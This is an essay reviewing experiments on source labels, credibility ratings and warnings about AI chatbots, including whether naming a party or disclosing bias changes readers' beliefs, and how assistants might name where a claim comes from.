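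These large changes are hard to reconcile with an experiment in which most people overlooked X's tag. Something else may have changed at the same time, which a before-and-after comparison can't rule out. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in showing that labels matter. In any case, people can stop sharing a post without doubting what it says.

Readers need less effort to use ratings of news sites, because someone else has already judged the source. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) gave a random group of people an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension for about three weeks. The extension put a green shield beside links to sites NewsGuard considered reliable and a red one beside links to sites it considered unreliable.

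The shields had no measurable effect on average. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing records for 968 of them. People who were offered an incentive to install the extension read about as much unreliable news as the others, and were just as likely to believe false stories about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to detect quite small effects.

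Most people had little to gain from the shields, since more than 65 per cent of those with browsing records had visited no unreliable news site in the preceding weeks. Among the tenth who read the least reliable news, the average rating of the sites they read improved by 5.4 per cent while the extension worked. It was 8.6 per cent higher in the two weeks after the free version ended. If the result is real, these people had learned which sites to avoid and no longer needed the shields. But the group had only about 97 members, and the researchers had not planned the comparison.

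NewsGuard gave green shields to both CNN and Fox News. Even a fair reliability rating may not show the woman whether the people behind a site want the council out of office.

### Naming the source and its interest

The party's name is harder to miss when it is in the sentence, because the woman reads it along with the claim. Names affect people's judgement. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), a paper about how AI systems should treat sources, describes a 2018 study by Hanel and colleagues in which American partisans read politically harmless aphorisms. Participants agreed with an aphorism more when its supposed author was a politician from their own party, and less when the author came from the other party.

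*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal? (2026)* reports a test in which simulated voters, language models answering as particular kinds of people, read posts on X by three Spanish party leaders. Naming the leader lowered agreement with the post and made it seem more offensive, for every leader and every topic. However, the simulated voters' opinions depended more on how the researchers had selected them than on whether the leader was named, so the result is weak evidence about real Spaniards.

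If the name is "City Rent Watch", the assistant would have to add that the party pays for the site, and perhaps that the party chose the starting date. The closest tested equivalent is YouTube's notice about RT, which tells viewers who pays for the channel without commenting on the video's accuracy. The notice changed viewers' opinions only if they already had a view of the Russian government and applied it to the video.

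### Warnings about the assistant

A developer can write a warning about the assistant without knowing anything about the party behind a claim, so the same warning could go on every answer. The warning's effect depends heavily on its content.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the view that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed not to invent evidence, tried to change their minds in three exchanges. Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and should be treated as helpful tools, not final authorities.

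The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Some of them also read about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

Among people who read no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 among those who read about the training data and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman, so the messages cut persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent. The even-handed notice had no detectable effect. Without a message, 34 per cent of people gave up their belief completely, compared with 22 per cent with the strongest message.

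Earlier experiments had found that people who noticed a chatbot's bias changed their minds about as much as those who didn't, but nobody had randomly assigned who would notice. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly varied whether people believed a chatbot was biased, and found that this belief made them harder to persuade. But the chatbot was arguing for the economists' consensus, so the suspicion helped people hold on to a mistaken view. A reader with the same suspicion could reject the statistics office's figure as readily as the party's.

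The strongest message was true but selective. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each version made his company look like an opponent. A note on a source's interests can be abused in the same way, because whoever writes it chooses which interests to mention.

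People who got the strongest message wrote and argued more, rather than dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. They also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again and slightly less trusting of chatbots in general.

A different general warning worked much better than the even-handed notice. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, participants then talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views, on housing policy in one experiment and on one of 15 political questions in the other. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48 per cent. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no measurable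 further effect.

The figure of 48 per cent is an average of percentage reductions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.42 points in the groups without a warning. The two averages differ because the chatbot was much more persuasive on some subjects than on others, which changes how much each result contributes to each average. By both measures, a warning of a few sentences had a clear effect, and trust in AI did not fall significantly.

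One possible reason this warning worked when the even-handed notice did not is that it described a motive. The notice mentioned unintended faults and reassured people that designers were trying to correct them, whereas Orchinik and Rand told people that someone might be using the chatbot to manipulate them. But the studies also differed in their subjects and in how they measured opinions, and nobody has tested the two texts against each other.

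The more effective wording is also less accurate for an ordinary assistant. The party has an interest in the rent figure, but the assistant that passes it on isn't trying to persuade anyone. Warning every user that the assistant might be manipulating them would usually be wrong, and people might learn to ignore the warning. Orchinik and Rand didn't test it on a chatbot that was giving balanced answers, so they can't say how much useful information it would lead people to reject.

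Labels that only identify a text as AI-written seem to have little effect on readers. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written argument for a little-known policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. On average the argument raised support for the policy by 9.74 points out of 100. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it didn't significantly change their support, how accurate they thought the argument was, or whether they would share it.

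The study's results make it unlikely that the reduction was more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the argument's effect. But the word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI, and people may react differently on subjects where they already hold firm views.

Such a label can also mislead. The Debrief reports on a study in which disclosing that AI had produced a text made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible. For partisan claims, the label is also of little use to a reader who asked an assistant, because she already knows that a machine wrote the sentence about rents.

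### Belief now and memory later

Nearly all of these experiments measured belief within minutes. At the end of the same survey, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants to pick from a list the bias the message had mentioned, and 76 to 80 per cent chose correctly. Nobody tested whether participants still remembered the bias a month later, or still trusted the chatbot less because of it.

The best evidence on lasting effects concerns tags that say whether a headline is true. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines and asked how accurate each one was. Some participants saw the tag "true" or "false" before the headline, some alongside it, and some after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines without tags.

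| When the tag appeared | Belief in false headlines a week later, compared with no tag (scale from 1 to 4) | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with no tag |
|---|---|---|
| Before the headline | +0.04 (could be chance) | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| With the headline | −0.08 | 8.6% fewer |
| After the rating | −0.12 | 25.3% fewer |

Tags shown after a headline helped most, mainly because they raised belief in the true headlines. For false headlines alone, the difference between tags shown with the headline and tags shown after it could be due to chance.

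This seems to contradict research on the sleeper effect, in which a distrusted message regained the most persuasive power when the discounting cue came after it. The findings can be reconciled because sleeper-effect researchers measure how much belief rises over time, while Brashier and colleagues compared final levels of belief.

Suppose readers who get no cue believe a claim with 60 per cent confidence, both immediately and a week later. A cue shown before the claim lowers their confidence to 50 per cent, and it stays there. A cue shown after the claim lowers it to 25 per cent, but the effect partly wears off, and a week later their confidence is 40 per cent. That 15-point rise is a sleeper effect, but these readers are still 10 points less confident than those who saw the cue first.

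Brashier and colleagues can't show whether this happened in their experiments. Participants who saw the tag last had already rated the headline, so the researchers didn't measure their belief just after the tag appeared. The researchers do think that people store a false claim together with its correction and then forget the correction, which would make belief rise in this way.

The cues also differ in the information they give. Someone who rates a headline as probably true and then sees "false" learns that she was wrong, and people remember surprising feedback well. She can't learn from the name of a party whether her guess about rents was right. The name may still surprise her if she took "City Rent Watch" for a neutral site, but nobody has tested whether that kind of surprise has the same effect. Brashier and colleagues add that the advantage may shrink when people scroll past headlines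 without judging them, and readers of AI answers seldom stop to rate what they read.

Not all results on timing agree. When Grady and colleagues tested warnings on invented political headlines, the advantage of any one position had largely disappeared after two weeks. Results measured after a week may also not hold after a month or two.

An assistant could name the party behind a claim in the same sentence as the claim, then mention the party's interest again at the end of the answer. The reader would know the source when she first judges the claim and be reminded of it after she has formed an opinion. This seems sensible, but no experiment has compared it with naming the party once. It also wouldn't help her a month later if she had forgotten both mentions.

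### Training assistants to name the origin

An assistant that routinely named sources with a stake in a claim would need no separate label. The clearest example is ChatGPT's answer about the petition against Taiwan's president, in the test by NPR and NewsGuard. ChatGPT traced the reported numbers to Chinese state media and noted that they did not seem to come from "publicly audited petition data".

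In one sentence, the reader learned who was behind the numbers and what evidence was missing. ChatGPT also presented the origin as an inference by writing that the numbers "appear" to come from those sources. She could reject the numbers, or look for better ones, without opening a link.

One good answer doesn't show how often ChatGPT does this. When NPR asked the companies about their approach, OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the passage OpenAI cited, the assistant should focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. This would favour the statistics office's claims over the party's, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should tell the reader about an accurate figure from a party.

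Anthropic comes closer with its aim that Claude should point out disputed claims and sources with a particular viewpoint. An assistant that did this would tell the woman about the party even if the figure was right. But stated aims are weak evidence of behaviour. Meta told NPR that it builds in protections at every stage, from filtering training data to safety training, but its assistant still attributed a Russian fabrication to *Le Point*.

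Loi proposes a more explicit set of rules for how AI systems should handle evidence. Under one of them, called provenance, a system would show whether a claim comes from its training, its own inference, the user's text or a page it looked up. For partisan claims, the reader would also need to know who published the page.

Loi also proposes that the system judge separately how good an argument is, how credible its source is, and whether that source really said it, which fits the problem better. Meta AI's answer did not address whether *Le Point* had really made the claim. A developer who rewarded answers just for naming a source could get more answers like that one, in which the named source is prominent and respectable but wrong.

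Readers may well listen to an assistant that raises doubts about a claim. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 people warnings about false information and attributed the warnings to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in the false information, and those attributed to an AI worked slightly better than the rest. But these warnings said that something was false, which is simpler than explaining that a true figure comes from someone with a stake in the issue.

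### Judging a claim by who makes it

An assistant that pays attention to sources can also judge them unfairly. In a study that Loi summarises, five chat models and one other system rated short political arguments attributed to different authors, giving 2,976 usable ratings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to College Republicans, a student group, and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation. For a civil-rights argument, the scores were almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.74.

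Naming CODEPINK made a difference to Sol's response only when the argument didn't fit what people would expect from the organisation. Simple distrust of CODEPINK should have counted against both arguments. Two of Anthropic's models showed similar effects on German and Swiss topics, while the older GPT-4o showed little sign of them.

The study had no anonymous version of the arguments, so CODEPINK's name may have lowered the score, or College Republicans' name may have raised it. The result therefore doesn't establish a penalty for arguments that don't match their author's politics.

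Loi's earlier, exploratory audit did include anonymous versions. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for Germany's limit on public debt at 0.65 without an author and at 0.60 when it was attributed to a leading Social Democrat, because the position didn't fit the party, according to the model's explanation. In another conversation, it raised its score for an argument for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal restraint, and explained that his supposed change of mind meant the case must be strong. The same model therefore treated a surprising author as a reason for doubt in one conversation and for belief in another. The audit was small, and the model usually saw all the versions in a single conversation, so earlier answers may have affected later ones.

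Loi argues against training assistants to ignore who makes a claim, except where the reader or the system can check everything directly, as with a mathematical proof. Most political claims are testimony, so people have to rely at least partly on someone's word. If the council reported that rents had risen 31 per cent, its report would be better evidence than the party's, because the figure hurts the council. An assistant that ignored sources would miss this, and one that marked down every claim from a surprising author would wrongly treat the council's report as weaker evidence.

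The case for ignoring sources is that expectations about them can turn into prejudice. Loi cites a test by Germani and Spitale in which a model's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85 per cent when no author was given and 0 per cent when the author was "a person from China". The model treated a Chinese person as sharing the Chinese government's position. Loi responds that a system should base its expectations on a source's public commitments and record, and should state those expectations so that others can challenge them. This is much easier when the source is a political party with a manifesto than when it is a private citizen.

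This favours telling the reader that the party supplied the figure over quietly giving the figure less weight. She can then disagree about how much the source matters, whereas she wouldn't know there was anything to disagree about if the assistant left the figure out because it distrusted the party.

### Who decides what gets a label

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found Russian state sources in chatbots' answers. Writing for the ISD, Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot companies block these sources, or else label them clearly and explain their origin, ownership and background. The ISD also proposes that the companies set up working groups to maintain a shared list of sources tied to states.

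Blocking has the advantage of not relying on readers to notice or remember anything. Companies may also have to block some outlets, because the EU has banned outlets such as RT. ISD wants the European Commission to clarify what the sanctions mean for chatbots. But a blocked outlet's claims can still appear on other sites, as the RT article on the Azerbaijani website showed.

Labels can miss such detours too. *Foreign influencer operations (2026)* points out that governments can turn to influencers, who don't carry the state-media label. A party can also avoid a label by paying for a site with a neutral name. ISD's list would include outlets that hide their ties to a state, but someone has to investigate each one first, which is feasible for well-known propaganda networks but much less so for every local campaign.

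Which outlets get labelled depends heavily on who decides, as Twitter's experience shows. Its 2020 policy covered state-affiliated accounts from Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France, but Bradshaw and colleagues note that in practice Twitter labelled only Russian and Chinese outlets. In April 2023, under Elon Musk, it labelled NPR "state-affiliated media", then dropped all such labels. An AI company that labelled political sources would face the same pressure from governments, owners and users, and domestic parties would have more reason to complain than foreign broadcasters do.

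A label can be easier to defend if it states a fact instead of a judgement. People can argue indefinitely about whether a site is "state-affiliated" or "partisan". If the label says "The opposition party pays for this site", the site's owners can get it corrected if it is wrong, and readers can decide whether the payment matters. However, this kind of label covers only interests that someone has disclosed or discovered.

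An assistant would also have to apply its rule to everyone. The council wants to stay in office and has its own reasons for choosing one rent figure over another. If only the party's figure carries a note, the council's may look neutral by comparison. Brashier and colleagues mention a finding that readers sometimes assume headlines without a warning are accurate because other headlines have one. The Twitter experiment found no such effect from state-media tags, but most participants hadn't noticed the tags.
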